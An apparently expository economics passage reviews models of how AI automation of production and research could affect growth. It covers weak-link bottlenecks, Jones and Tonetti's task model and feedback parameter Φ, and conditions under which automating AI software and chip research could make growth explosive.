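Agrawal and colleagues start from the view that new ideas are combinations of old ones. Thirty ideas can be combined in more than a billion ways, and each additional idea doubles the number. Nobody can examine all the combinations, so progress depends on picking the promising ones. They assume that the number a team can usefully search grows only in proportion to the stock of ideas, which prevents explosive growth in the model.

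Agrawal and colleagues divide a research project into four stages. A team finds a question, has an idea for answering it, generates specific designs and tests them. In drug discovery, the question might be how to block a malfunctioning protein. The idea might be to use a class of small molecules that could bind to it, and the designs would be particular molecules in that class. If each molecule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the team needs about 1,000 tests on average. An AI model that raises the chance to 1 in 100 cuts this to about 100. Agrawal and colleagues expect the largest gains at the design stage, where there are too many possibilities to test them all, the goal is clear and past results provide plenty of data. One AI system, GNoME, predicted the stability of more than two million possible crystals and picked out 380,000 as stable, which saved researchers from running computationally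 demanding simulations on the rest.

This model multiplies the productivities of the four stages to get overall research productivity, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. This is in tension with the paper's emphasis on bottlenecks. The formula assumes that a team's size depends on the number of tests it has to run, so better designs, which need fewer tests, would free most of its staff. A laboratory that spends half its time on work other than testing would gain less. Structural biology provides some evidence of this. After DeepMind released AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret the predictions.

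Agrawal and colleagues also use Romer's version of the idea production function, with β = 0. Any lasting improvement in search therefore raises the growth rate permanently, and they would call a rise from 2% to 4% transformational. With β = 3.1, the same doubling of research productivity gives only the 25% level effect. Their model is useful for showing where in a project AI helps, but it can't be used to determine how much growth would result, because whether the faster growth lasts depends on the value chosen for β.

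In Agrawal and colleagues' account, research needs human judgement throughout. People decide which anomalies matter, which explanations are plausible and how to weigh a drug's effectiveness against its safety. The paper assumes that such judgement will remain hard for AI for about ten years, but accepts that AI may eventually match people. If that happens sooner, the model becomes the fully automated case, in which the number of scientists no longer limits research.

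### Faster rivals and less ambitious research

Better search tools don't necessarily lead firms to search for better things. Aghion and colleagues raised one version of this problem, which is that an inventor profits from a new product only until a rival replaces it. If AI brings the next invention sooner, the reward for the human part of research shrinks. In an appendix, they model a case in which automating one of two steps in innovation discourages people from doing the other, and growth falls.

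*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) applies the same mechanism to firms' choice of research. Combining ideas from distant fields succeeds less often than combining ideas from neighbouring ones, but adds much more when it works. AI makes every combination more likely to succeed, especially distant ones, which encourages firms to be more ambitious. But AI also helps competitors, and a distant combination gives them more to build on, so a firm that invents something radical may hold the market only briefly.

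In the main simulation, firms aim for more distant combinations as AI takes on more research tasks, until it does about 80% of them. After that, firms choose closer ones. Knowledge growth still keeps rising because discoveries come more often. Growth slows only under other settings, in which distant discoveries are more valuable, lead to more follow-up work and attract more new competitors. Distance then peaks when AI does about 25% of tasks, and growth peaks at about 70%. Beyond that, the higher frequency of discoveries no longer makes up for their smaller size.

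These percentages are only illustrative, because Bazzichi and colleagues chose the settings without fitting them to data. The reversal also depends on the assumption that distant discoveries open more opportunities for rivals than close ones do. Without it, firms would never become less ambitious as AI did more of the work. The economist Joshua Gans gets the opposite order in models where AI fills gaps between known results. In these models, limited AI draws scientists towards incremental work, and only very capable AI draws them towards novel questions. That move to novel questions can slow growth by spreading knowledge more thinly.

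Bazzichi and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how AI affects research. Hao and colleagues, who studied natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025, found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. Hill and Stein found that after the release of AlphaFold2, basic research shifted towards proteins whose structure was previously unknown.

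## The view that slowly improving tasks keep the acceleration gradual

In the models of the last section, growth can explode if machines do every task, but may rise only a little if they do most. Charles Jones, who helped to build some of those models, thinks the economy could spend decades between these two cases. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, his essay in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, argues that AI may well lift US growth above its long-run 2%, but that weak links, the essential tasks that improve slowly, will hold back the rise. In its account, the large gains come only after machines take over the vast majority of those tasks.

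His main example is the computer. A desktop machine has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. Economists also call the idea that one weak part can limit the whole the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle would have been lost even if every other part had been perfect.

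Jones also offers a pessimistic reading of history. Electric power, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in the past 150 years, yet none moved the United States off its 2% growth path for long. Perhaps ideas kept getting harder to find, and each great invention only stopped growth from slowing. AI might then only keep growth from slowing for another 50 years. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) called this the worst case and said he was more persuaded that AI would change things profoundly, if not over five years then over 25.

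On his blog, Conversable Economist, the journal's managing editor, Timothy Taylor, instead takes the essay as a reason to expect modest effects on total growth for a decade or two. He adds that the largest benefits may not show up in growth figures, for instance if AI-based research gives people decades more of healthy life. The two readings are compatible, since a slow change can still become a large one. In slides from February 2026, Jones guesses that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

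Weak links don't delay AI's dangers the way they delay growth. Large gains in output require improving nearly every link in the chain, but breaking one link can stop the whole chain. Someone who used a superhuman programming model to hack the financial system could therefore do serious damage long before the same model made the economy much richer.

### What a perfect machine would add

A short formula shows how strong the argument is. Suppose all tasks fall into two groups, with outputs Y₁ and Y₂, and machines become infinitely productive at the first group while their productivity at the second stays the same. Let s be the first group's share of spending before the change. The two-task formula from the start of the report then gives the result in three steps.

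1. In a competitive economy, the second group's share of spending is 1 − s = (Y₂/Y)^((σ−1)/σ).
2. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As Y₁ becomes infinite, its term in the formula shrinks to zero, and total output becomes simply Y₂.
3. New output divided by old output is therefore Y₂/Y. Solving step 1 for that ratio gives

gain in output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When s is small, the percentage gain is roughly s × σ/(1−σ), which at σ = 0.5 is just s.

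| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| A third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use the first two rows. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely good software would make the country about 2% richer if σ = 0.5. The second row roughly represents all cognitive work, assuming it earns half of the two thirds of GDP that goes to labour. At their preferred σ of 0.3, perfect automation of that work adds 19% (their draft prints 18%). Doubling the output of those tasks would already add 14%, and all later improvements together would add at most another five percentage points.

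Jones's published essay also gives a figure of 19%, but under different assumptions. Conversable Economist reports that AI replaces half of all economic inputs in the essay's case, and the formula gives the same result for half of GDP at σ = 0.2.

The formula also holds the output of the second group fixed, so it leaves the people who used to do the automated tasks idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, those tasks would have 50% more resources, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 78% instead of 19%. An accountant won't immediately make a good electrician, so the actual gain is probably between these two figures. This is still a one-time gain, but 78% over twenty years would add almost three percentage points to annual growth, which is a large increase.

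At σ = 1 the gain is infinite, because no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti see this as an argument for a σ below 1, since perfect software alone clearly wouldn't make anyone infinitely rich.

### What automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti then ask how much of past growth came from automation. Their most recent full draft (version 0.4, March 2026) covers US private business and agriculture from about 1950, and four industries from 1987. They warn on its first page that the numbers may change.

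In Jones and Tonetti's task model, productivity can grow because machines get better at their tasks, because people get better at theirs, or for other reasons, such as better products. Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing at first, because firms switch just when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new firms. New firms contribute almost nothing if only Google's first year is counted, but a great deal if all its later growth is included.

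Their main equation is

TFP growth = (people's improvement + other sources) + capital share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

For private business since 1950, the numbers are 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, allowing for rounding. Machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at individual tasks, and almost all TFP growth comes from that gap.

Nobody measures the gap directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from how automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks. They estimate that machines took over 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year. With σ = 0.3, this alone would make labour 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4%, more effective a year. The measured rise was 2.3%, which leaves −0.1% for everything else, including any improvement in people's skill at their tasks. The gap has to explain the rest of TFP growth.

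The official TFP figures already take out the effect of more schooling, which makes it less odd that people have barely improved. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate of today would be than a graduate of 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer, and the answer is probably not much.

The gap ranges from 3.2 points a year in agriculture to 9.5 in the computer industry. All these figures are lower bounds if the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. The assumption is plausible, and future work could test it.

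They also calculate what would have happened if firms had given machines no new tasks after 1950, while the machines kept improving at the tasks they already had. TFP growth in private business would have lost at least 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points a year, or 87% before rounding. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that hardly any spending went to them, and further improvement would have hardly mattered. For the industries where the calculation stops new automation in 1987 instead, the loss is 20% of TFP growth for computers, 50% for retail and for software, and 57% for motor vehicles. These losses are smaller partly because the later start leaves less time for the effect to build up.

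The exercise assumes that engineers would have improved machines at the same pace with no new tasks to use them on. They probably wouldn't have, so the exercise is more a way to divide past growth among its sources than an estimate of what would have happened without new tasks. It also helps explain how computing power could grow 100-million-fold without explosive economic growth. Most of the improvement went to tasks that soon accounted for little spending, and the economy grew only as fast as machines took on new tasks.

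### Automation that speeds itself up

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which uses the same mix of tasks as everything else, so automating production also automates research. A later section considers whether laboratories have weak links of their own. New ideas follow the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3.

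New ideas make both machines and people better at their tasks, but they improve machines much more. In the slower of two versions of the model, a 1% increase in ideas makes machines 4.1% better and people 0.5% better. Machines then become the cheaper choice for more tasks, which raises output and with it the research budget, so the next round of ideas comes sooner. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. They rank tasks from most to least suitable for machines, along a curve fitted to US automation and capital income between 1950 and 2023.

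The model has two scenarios. In the first, machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had across private business. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those of the computer industry.

| | Past pattern continues | All machines improve as computers did |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Growth of income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
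| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Income compared with a constant-growth trend | 1.13 times in 2060 | 2.4 times in 2040 |
| Φ (strength of the feedback) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

Growth accelerates in both cases. In the first, it accelerates so slowly that a person who retired in 2060 might never have noticed. In the second, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth would become extremely fast until something outside the model stopped it.

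The figures in the first column are slightly inconsistent. For income to be 13% above trend by 2060, growth would have to average about 2.3% from 2020, so it would pass 2.5% well before 2075. In newer slides, from May 2026, Jones puts income 15% above trend in 2060 in the slow case, and growth at 13% by 2040 in the fast case.

The dates in the fast case also call for some caution. It starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual US rate, but US growth has not doubled in any lasting way since. The case makes more sense if its years are counted from when machines in general begin to improve like computers. Growth would then be near 10% after twenty years and explode before forty.

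### How strong the feedback is

Jones and Tonetti sum up the feedback in one number, Φ (phi). It answers a simple question. If output were 1% higher, and the economy spent the usual share of that on research, how much more income per person would the resulting ideas and automation eventually bring? The formula, for the case where people's share of tasks dwindles but never quite reaches zero, is

Φ = (λ/β) × (θℓ + (s_K/(1−s_K)) × θk)

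- λ/β is the long-run rise in ideas from 1% more research, here one third of a percent.
- θℓ is how much 1% more ideas improves people at their tasks, which is 0.5%.
- θk is the same for machines, 4.13% in the slow case and 9.96% in the fast one.
- s_K is the capital share. In this version of the model it settles at about 36%, so s_K/(1−s_K) is about 0.57.

The fraction s_K/(1−s_K) is there because better machines raise output, and part of that output is invested in more machines. The slow case gives (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13)/3, or 0.95, and the fast case gives 2.06.

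When Φ is below 1, each round of the feedback loop returns less than went in, and growth settles at a steady rate of Φ × n/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. When Φ is above 1, each round returns more than went in, and growth explodes even with a constant population. This threshold is similar to the one for automated research in the last section, where explosion required f/(1−α) to exceed β.

With Φ = 0.95 and population growth of 1%, the steady growth rate is 19% a year. This is surprisingly high for the slow scenario, but it deserves little weight because it depends so heavily on the assumptions. The rate would be 9% at Φ = 0.90, 49% at Φ = 0.98, and zero if the population stopped growing. The economy would also take so long to reach the steady rate that it is of very little use for predicting growth this century.

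Even with Φ = 2.06, growth doesn't explode suddenly. A simplified equation with that much feedback and initial growth of 4.2% reaches infinity after 1 ÷ (1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. The full model takes nearly 40 years because people still do some of the tasks for most of that time, and those tasks limit everything else.

Jones and Tonetti give a second way to calculate Φ, using only current growth rates. They add the rate at which people improve to the gain from concentrating them on fewer tasks, then divide by total output growth of about 3%. In the slow case, with an automation rate of 1.7%, this gives (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1. In the fast case, with a rate of 4%, it gives about 2. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how quickly machines are taking over tasks now.

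### If some tasks always need people

Historical data can show how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, but not whether they will ever take over the last few. Jones and Tonetti therefore model three possible outcomes.

In one ending, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes, as in the fully automated economy of the last section. In another, 3% of tasks always need a person. Growth still rises for a long time, but then falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, because those tasks hold back everything else. Their examples of work that could resist automation for several decades include caring for a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. In the third ending, which they use as a baseline, the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it.

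A permanent remainder also limits the eventual level of income. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up 95% of the economy, the formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output at σ = 0.3. Output would rise without limit only if machines became infinitely good at the last 5% too.

Yet in the slow case the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, mostly because people's share of tasks shrinks so slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81% of tasks in 2023, leaving 19% for people. If machines take on 2% of the remaining tasks each year, people's share falls from 19% to 3% in about 90 years, or somewhat sooner when the pace picks up. Until then, an economy where the last 3% can never be automated looks like one where it can. In the fast case people's share shrinks much faster, and the differences between the paths matter within the lifetimes of people now at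 work.

For the same reason, nobody could use growth data from the next few decades to tell which ending lies ahead. If the slow case is right, whether AI could ever replace a good kindergarten teacher also has almost no bearing on growth before 2060. In *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February 2026, Balsinde sees hope in the delay, because people may have time to deal with inequality, politics and the risks of AI itself before growth takes off. Jones's point about broken links is a reason for caution, since the risks needn't follow the same timetable as growth.

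### A historian made of software

The weakest input is the automation rate, because no statistical office records how many of the economy's tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They call the result a heroic measurement.

For each sector, they had the language model list about 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. An entry could be 0%, 35% or 100%. They averaged the entries, giving every task equal weight, and found that the automated share in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. The work is still at an early stage. In the appendix, the prompt for car manufacturing asks the model to consider the fraction of farms that have automated the task, evidently a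 leftover from the agricultural version.

An error in the automation rate would matter a great deal. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate, machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 in private business and turns negative in software. Their draft doesn't report lost growth for this test, but with a capital share of 35%, a lead of 0.1 points can account for only about 3% of TFP growth, compared with 87% at the original rate.

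Half the rate isn't far-fetched either. Starting from the same third in 1950, machines would have done 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%. It's hard to say what evidence would convince a sceptic of one figure over the other, because a "task" can be as broad as managing a factory.

A halved rate would also change the forecast. Under Jones and Tonetti's own shortcut, Φ would fall to between 0.57 and 0.77. The lower figure applies if the growth that automation no longer explains came from sources that will fade, and the higher one if it came from people getting better at their tasks. Long-run growth would then be between 1.3% and 3.3% a year. This is a rough calculation, and a full recalibration would change other parameters too, but at the lower end growth would slow down instead of accelerating.

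Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times, which would show how much the answers vary from run to run. Their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), also list Google's Gemini as a check on ChatGPT. Both steps would help with random error but would not catch a bias that language models share because they were trained on the same histories. A sample of tasks coded by people who know the industries would therefore be more useful.

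### The choice of σ

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti base this value on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. One review of that literature gives 0.3, and two recent studies give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures are upper bounds on the σ between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more. Given these bounds, 0.3 is a reasonable choice, though the studies don't rule out 0.5.

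Automation remains the main source of historical growth across a fairly wide range of σ, as long as ChatGPT's estimates are about right. With σ = 0.1, machines' lead in private business is 2.2 percentage points a year, and freezing automation in 1950 removes at least 57% of TFP growth. With σ = 0.5, the lead is 6.2 points and the freeze removes 134% of that growth, so productivity would have fallen.

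Jones and Tonetti changed σ between drafts, which shows how much their forecasts depend on it. In January they used 0.5, which made Φ 1.40. Growth then exploded even in a calibration based on the whole private sector, though the simple equation put the date 178 years away. In March they used 0.3, Φ fell to 0.95, and growth no longer exploded in the baseline. Income in 2060 changed much less, from 19% above trend to 13%. The choice of σ therefore determines whether growth eventually explodes, but it makes only a small difference to anyone planning for the next 35 years.

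### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

Most critics accept the history but doubt that we can learn much about AI from it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, calls the accounting very reasonable but points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. His objections were to an earlier draft but also apply to the March one.

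The model has a single stock of ideas, which improves all machines in step. Real firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them back, since improving a weak link raises output most. The model leaves this out, though it would speed up growth. How much it would help depends on why those tasks have been slow to improve. If hardly anyone has tried to automate rewiring because electricians were cheap enough, more research could change that quickly, but if people have tried hard and failed, the extra spending would achieve less. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge a related limit in their historical exercise, noting that research effort would presumably shift with the set of tasks machines can do.

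Coey also argues that AI may change the idea production function itself by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. In the slow case, Φ is 0.95. If β fell from 3 to about 2.8, Φ would rise above 1 and steady growth would become explosive. But even at β = 2, where Φ is 1.43, the simple equation puts the explosion 116 years away. At β = 1, it is 27 years away. AI would have to make ideas much easier to find before this objection changed the outlook for the next few decades.

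Another objection is that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Research money buys ideas in general, and a better AI system cannot speed up work on its successor until the rest of the economy has grown. This is the most serious omission, because people who expect very fast growth usually have that loop in mind. The next section deals with it.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers, a kind of labour that firms can accumulate through investment. This changes the formal model less than it seems to, because its machines can already do any task if they are good enough at it. The main question is whether AI makes machines much better at many of the remaining tasks at the same time, whereas the fitted curve implies that machines take them over one after another.

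He also doubts that people and machines simply replace each other within a task, since so many people now use AI as a partner. If a nurse with an AI assistant gets better at night care every year, then the last human tasks improve faster than 0.5% a year, and their rate of improvement sets the floor for long-run growth. Jones and Tonetti could partly answer this within their framework by splitting night care into the parts a machine does and the parts a nurse does, and counting the assistant's progress under the machine. The nurse's overall productivity can still rise, because the two parts depend on each other. But Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% by introspection, and it matters a lot in the ending where people keep 3% of tasks.

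Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak in 2026, disputes the model's automation rate. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fast case, and thinks the model would produce a similar result with his inputs. (The draft he discusses uses σ = 0.2, even lower than in March.) The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems whose learning carries over from one task to another, whereas earlier machines did one job each. He predicts that by around 2030 robots will be able to do general labour about as well as a typical person, and AI will outperform people at any of Jones's examples of hard tasks that are actually needed for growth.

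His evidence is that AI models can complete steadily longer software tasks, and that robots in early demonstrations handle objects with some dexterity. The software trend is strong evidence about cognitive work, but extending it to wiring and nursing is a forecast. Jones offers self-driving cars as a counterexample, since they first finished a desert race in 2005 and were still spreading slowly more than 20 years later. However, one technology is weak support for a general rule, and mistakes in driving have unusually serious consequences.

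Jones and Tonetti answer this sort of criticism with their second calibration. They describe the two calibrations as extremes and say the real transition will probably mix them. The fast one is extreme by past standards, since it assumes that every machine in the economy matches the record of the best-performing industry. But it also assumes that machines take over tasks gradually, so it isn't a true upper limit. A general-purpose robot would break that assumption, and neither calibration describes what would follow.

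Bayesian Investor thinks σ would no longer matter after such a robot, because human labour would no longer be the weak link. That goes too far, since he expects other limits to remain, such as the supply of energy. If energy is essential and slow to expand, the same formula applies with power stations in place of people. The difference is that machines can build more power stations, whereas new electricians have to be trained.

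## The view that automated research can make growth explosive

Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out the loop in which AI improves AI directly. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, described that loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than they could. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He didn't work out whether each improvement would come sooner than the last, or how the improvements would affect output.

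Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, tied the idea to growth theory and economic history. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. One explanation is that better technology fed more people, who then had more ideas. This feedback ended around 1880, because people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, and growth has been roughly steady since. If AI systems could replace people in both production and research, higher output could again lead to more ideas, because it could pay for manufacturing more AI systems.

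A simple curve fitted to 12,000 years of output data reaches infinity in 2047. This is weak evidence for explosive growth, because the steady growth of the past century has not followed the accelerating pattern. In the survey of economists that Davidson found most relevant, every expert was 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, but they answered without being given any information about advanced AI. Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century was "plausible but far from certain".

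He used "explosive" to mean growth of world output above 30% a year. This is a looser test than output becoming infinite at a finite date, because the growth rate could pass 30% and then level off.

### Three routes to 30% growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons why AI that can do people's work might push economic growth past 30% a year. Both worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends.

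One reason is increasing returns. When machines can do all the work, investment can expand every input except natural resources. If 1% more research eventually raises technology by about 0.32%, growth explodes, in the mathematical sense, when 1% more of all those inputs raises output by at least 0.68%. The increase in output would be 1% if land and minerals didn't matter, so they could limit production considerably without preventing an explosion.

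Digital workers could also be cheap, which would matter even without further technological progress. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, again assuming 10^15 operations a second, the hardware for one digital worker would have cost about $15,000 in 2023. Growth would then exceed 30% a year in an economy that invested 20% of its output, a typical share for a Western country.

But this result is sensitive to the cost of a digital worker. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, each worker costs ten times as much and 30% growth is out of reach at 2023 prices. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in roughly eight years. The $15,000 figure also excludes the cost of a physical body. An industrial welding robot cost about $100,000, and if every digital worker needed one at that price, the economy would have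 to invest more than 80% of its output.

Finally, a level effect could be large enough to produce several years of 30% growth. If machines became extremely productive at 90% of tasks and everyone moved to the other 10%, output would rise a hundredfold with σ = 0.5. Growth would average at least 30% a year if this happened within about 18 years. The gains in the last section were much smaller because machines took over a third or half of the economy and the people they replaced stayed idle. A hundredfold rise would need far more hardware than exists. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force.

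### From one research field to several

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They divide research into fields, including AI software, computer chips and all other technology. In the technological loop, discoveries in one field speed up research in the others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more of the machines that do research.

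In the simplest case, AI does all the research in a single field, AI software, and the number and quality of chips stay fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If β is 1, further progress also becomes twice as hard, so the two effects cancel and software improves at a constant rate. Progress accelerates if β is below 1 and slows down if it is above 1.

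Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), an informal note that came before the full model, estimates β for software at a little over 0.8, with a range of about 0.3 to 2.5. The note reports the inverse of β, which is the number of times software doubles when research input doubles. It gives about a 50% chance that software research alone would accelerate.

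Progress in two fields can accelerate together even if it couldn't in either field alone. Suppose β is 2 for software and 1.5 for chips, and AI does all the research in both. Progress in each field would slow down if the other stood still. But better software and better chips both increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for software quality), which both fields use. If effective compute rises by 10%, software can advance by 5% and chips by 6.7%. Together these advances raise effective compute by another 12%, so the next round is larger.

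The general rule is that growth explodes when the spillovers between fields outweigh the diminishing returns within them. If a 1% advance in software raises research input for chips by a%, and a 1% advance in chips raises research input for software by b%, with no other links, growth explodes when

a × b > β_S × β_H

where β_S and β_H are the values of β for software and for chips (hardware).

### The condition for an explosion

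With the economic loop included, and with σ = 1 and λ = 1 throughout, the condition is

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α) × β_A) > 1

- f_Y is the share of people's tasks in producing goods and services that AI takes over.
- f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares of research tasks that AI takes over in software, in chips and in all other technology.
- β_S, β_H and β_A measure how quickly progress gets harder in each of those fields.
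- 1−α is the labour share of income before AI takes over any tasks.

The left side is the strength of the whole feedback, meaning how much additional effective compute a 1% increase eventually brings if the population stays constant.

1. Effective compute is software efficiency × chip performance per dollar × the amount invested in chips. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of these three, and investment grows with output.
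2. With 1% more effective compute, research input for software rises by f_S%. This supports an eventual advance of f_S/β_S% in software. In the same way, chips advance by f_H/β_H%.
3. AI also does more of the work of producing goods, which raises output by f_Y% once other capital has caught up.
4. Other technology advances by f_A/β_A%. Dividing by the labour share gives the rise in output, because a richer economy also builds more machines.

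If these gains add up to more than 1%, each round of the loop is larger than the one before. The condition for automated research from two sections ago, f/(1−α) > β, is that the fourth term alone exceeds 1%.

The paper's values are β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2 and β_A = 3.1, with a labour share of 0.6. A later section explains how economists measured them. The last column below shows the effect of doubling β_H.

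| What AI takes over | Strength of the feedback | Share needed for explosion | Share needed if β_H = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same share of everything | 7.5 × f | 13% | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 6 × f | 17% | 29% |
| Chip research only | 5 × f | 20% | 40% |
| Software research only | 1 × f | on the boundary at 100% | on the boundary at 100% |
| Goods and services only | 1 × f | on the boundary at 100% | on the boundary at 100% |
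| Other research only | 0.5 × f | never | never |

The low thresholds come mainly from chips, where past research has had unusually high returns. β_H could well be higher for research by AI. Forethought reduces its estimate of the return to chip research by 40% because it assumes that human thinking makes up only 60% of the input. It also expects further progress to be harder, because the easiest improvements have already been made and the current type of chip is approaching physical limits.

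The 13% is also harder to reach than it sounds. With σ = 1, each task keeps the same share of spending however cheap computing becomes, so payments for AI would have to equal 13% of what people now earn in production. That is about 8% of national income, more than four times what the United States spends on information-processing equipment.

### Why the simulation takes six years

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The feedback has a strength of 1.33, of which software contributes exactly 1 and the other sectors 0.33.

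In a rough version of the model, the number of human researchers is constant and spending on chips keeps pace with output. If at first software efficiency triples every year, chips double their performance per dollar every two and a half years, and other technology improves by 1% a year, growth becomes infinite after a little over five years. If all three starting rates were half as high, it would take exactly twice as long.

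The value of β_S matters far more. Raising it from 1 to 1.25, which is well within the range of estimates, moves the date from about five years away to about thirty. Growth still explodes because the total feedback is 1.13, but each round adds much less. Without the 5% automation outside software, there would be no such date, though software would still improve faster and faster as long as people kept making more and better chips.

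The short timetable also assumes that software can keep improving. In the rough version, software becomes about 300,000 times as efficient in the first four years. A limit below that would end the acceleration early, unless chips or the wider economy had by then advanced enough to sustain it. Forethought expects any acceleration to end in a plateau, at an unknown level. The simulation is therefore better evidence that AI progress could speed up sharply within a few years than that output would explode in six years.

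### When tasks don't substitute easily

Setting σ = 1 assumes that tasks substitute for one another fairly easily and that none is essential. If σ is 0.5, the last section's formula limits the gain from perfect machines in 5% of the economy to about 5%. Automating a fixed 5% outside software would then add almost nothing to the feedback, and the simulation's result would disappear.

Davidson and colleagues deal with this case later in their paper and find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The required speed follows from the task model, in which a 1% cut in people's remaining tasks raises their effective input by 1/(1−σ)%, as long as machines are plentiful. If each 1% rise in effective compute lets AI take over m% of the tasks people still do, m/(1−σ) replaces f in the condition.

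At σ = 0.5, the 13% threshold corresponds to an m of 6.6%, which means AI would have to take over about 4.5% of the remaining tasks with each doubling of effective compute, in every research field and in production. In the rough simulation, effective compute initially doubles about twice a year, so AI would need to take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. At σ = 0.3, the yearly share would be about 12%.

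Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation has historically proceeded at 1.7% a year, and even their fast scenario assumes only 4%. Automation would therefore have to be five to seven times as fast as in the past, and to speed up further as growth in computing power sped up. A general-purpose technology might make this possible, but here an explosion requires people's share of tasks to keep shrinking, whereas with σ = 1 a constant 13% is enough. A later section covers how these bottlenecks affect research itself, where experiments also need computing power.

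### Automating ordinary work instead

Some people who expect explosive growth think research will be only a small part of the cause. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett start with the sources of past growth. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, private research and development contributed 0.2 percentage points of this. Erdil and Barnett add about the same for public research, so research explains only about a fifth of the total. Machines and buildings contributed around half, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

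They also point out that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. Automating ordinary work would therefore be worth far more than automating research, and a much larger economy could invest more and improve its technology in many ways besides formal research. They think this could make growth at least ten times as fast as today.

The one-fifth figure understates research's contribution to growth, because firms buy many of their new machines in response to new technology. With a labour share of 0.6, a TFP gain of 0.4 points a year eventually produces about 0.67 points of output growth, or around 35% of the total. Even so, the explosion condition partly supports Erdil and Barnett. Automating a given share of goods and services adds about twice as much to the feedback as automating the same share of general research. Software research has the same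 effect as goods and services, but chip research has five times the effect of either. The disagreement is therefore mostly about research on AI and chips, which is a small part of the economy but feeds directly back into computing power.

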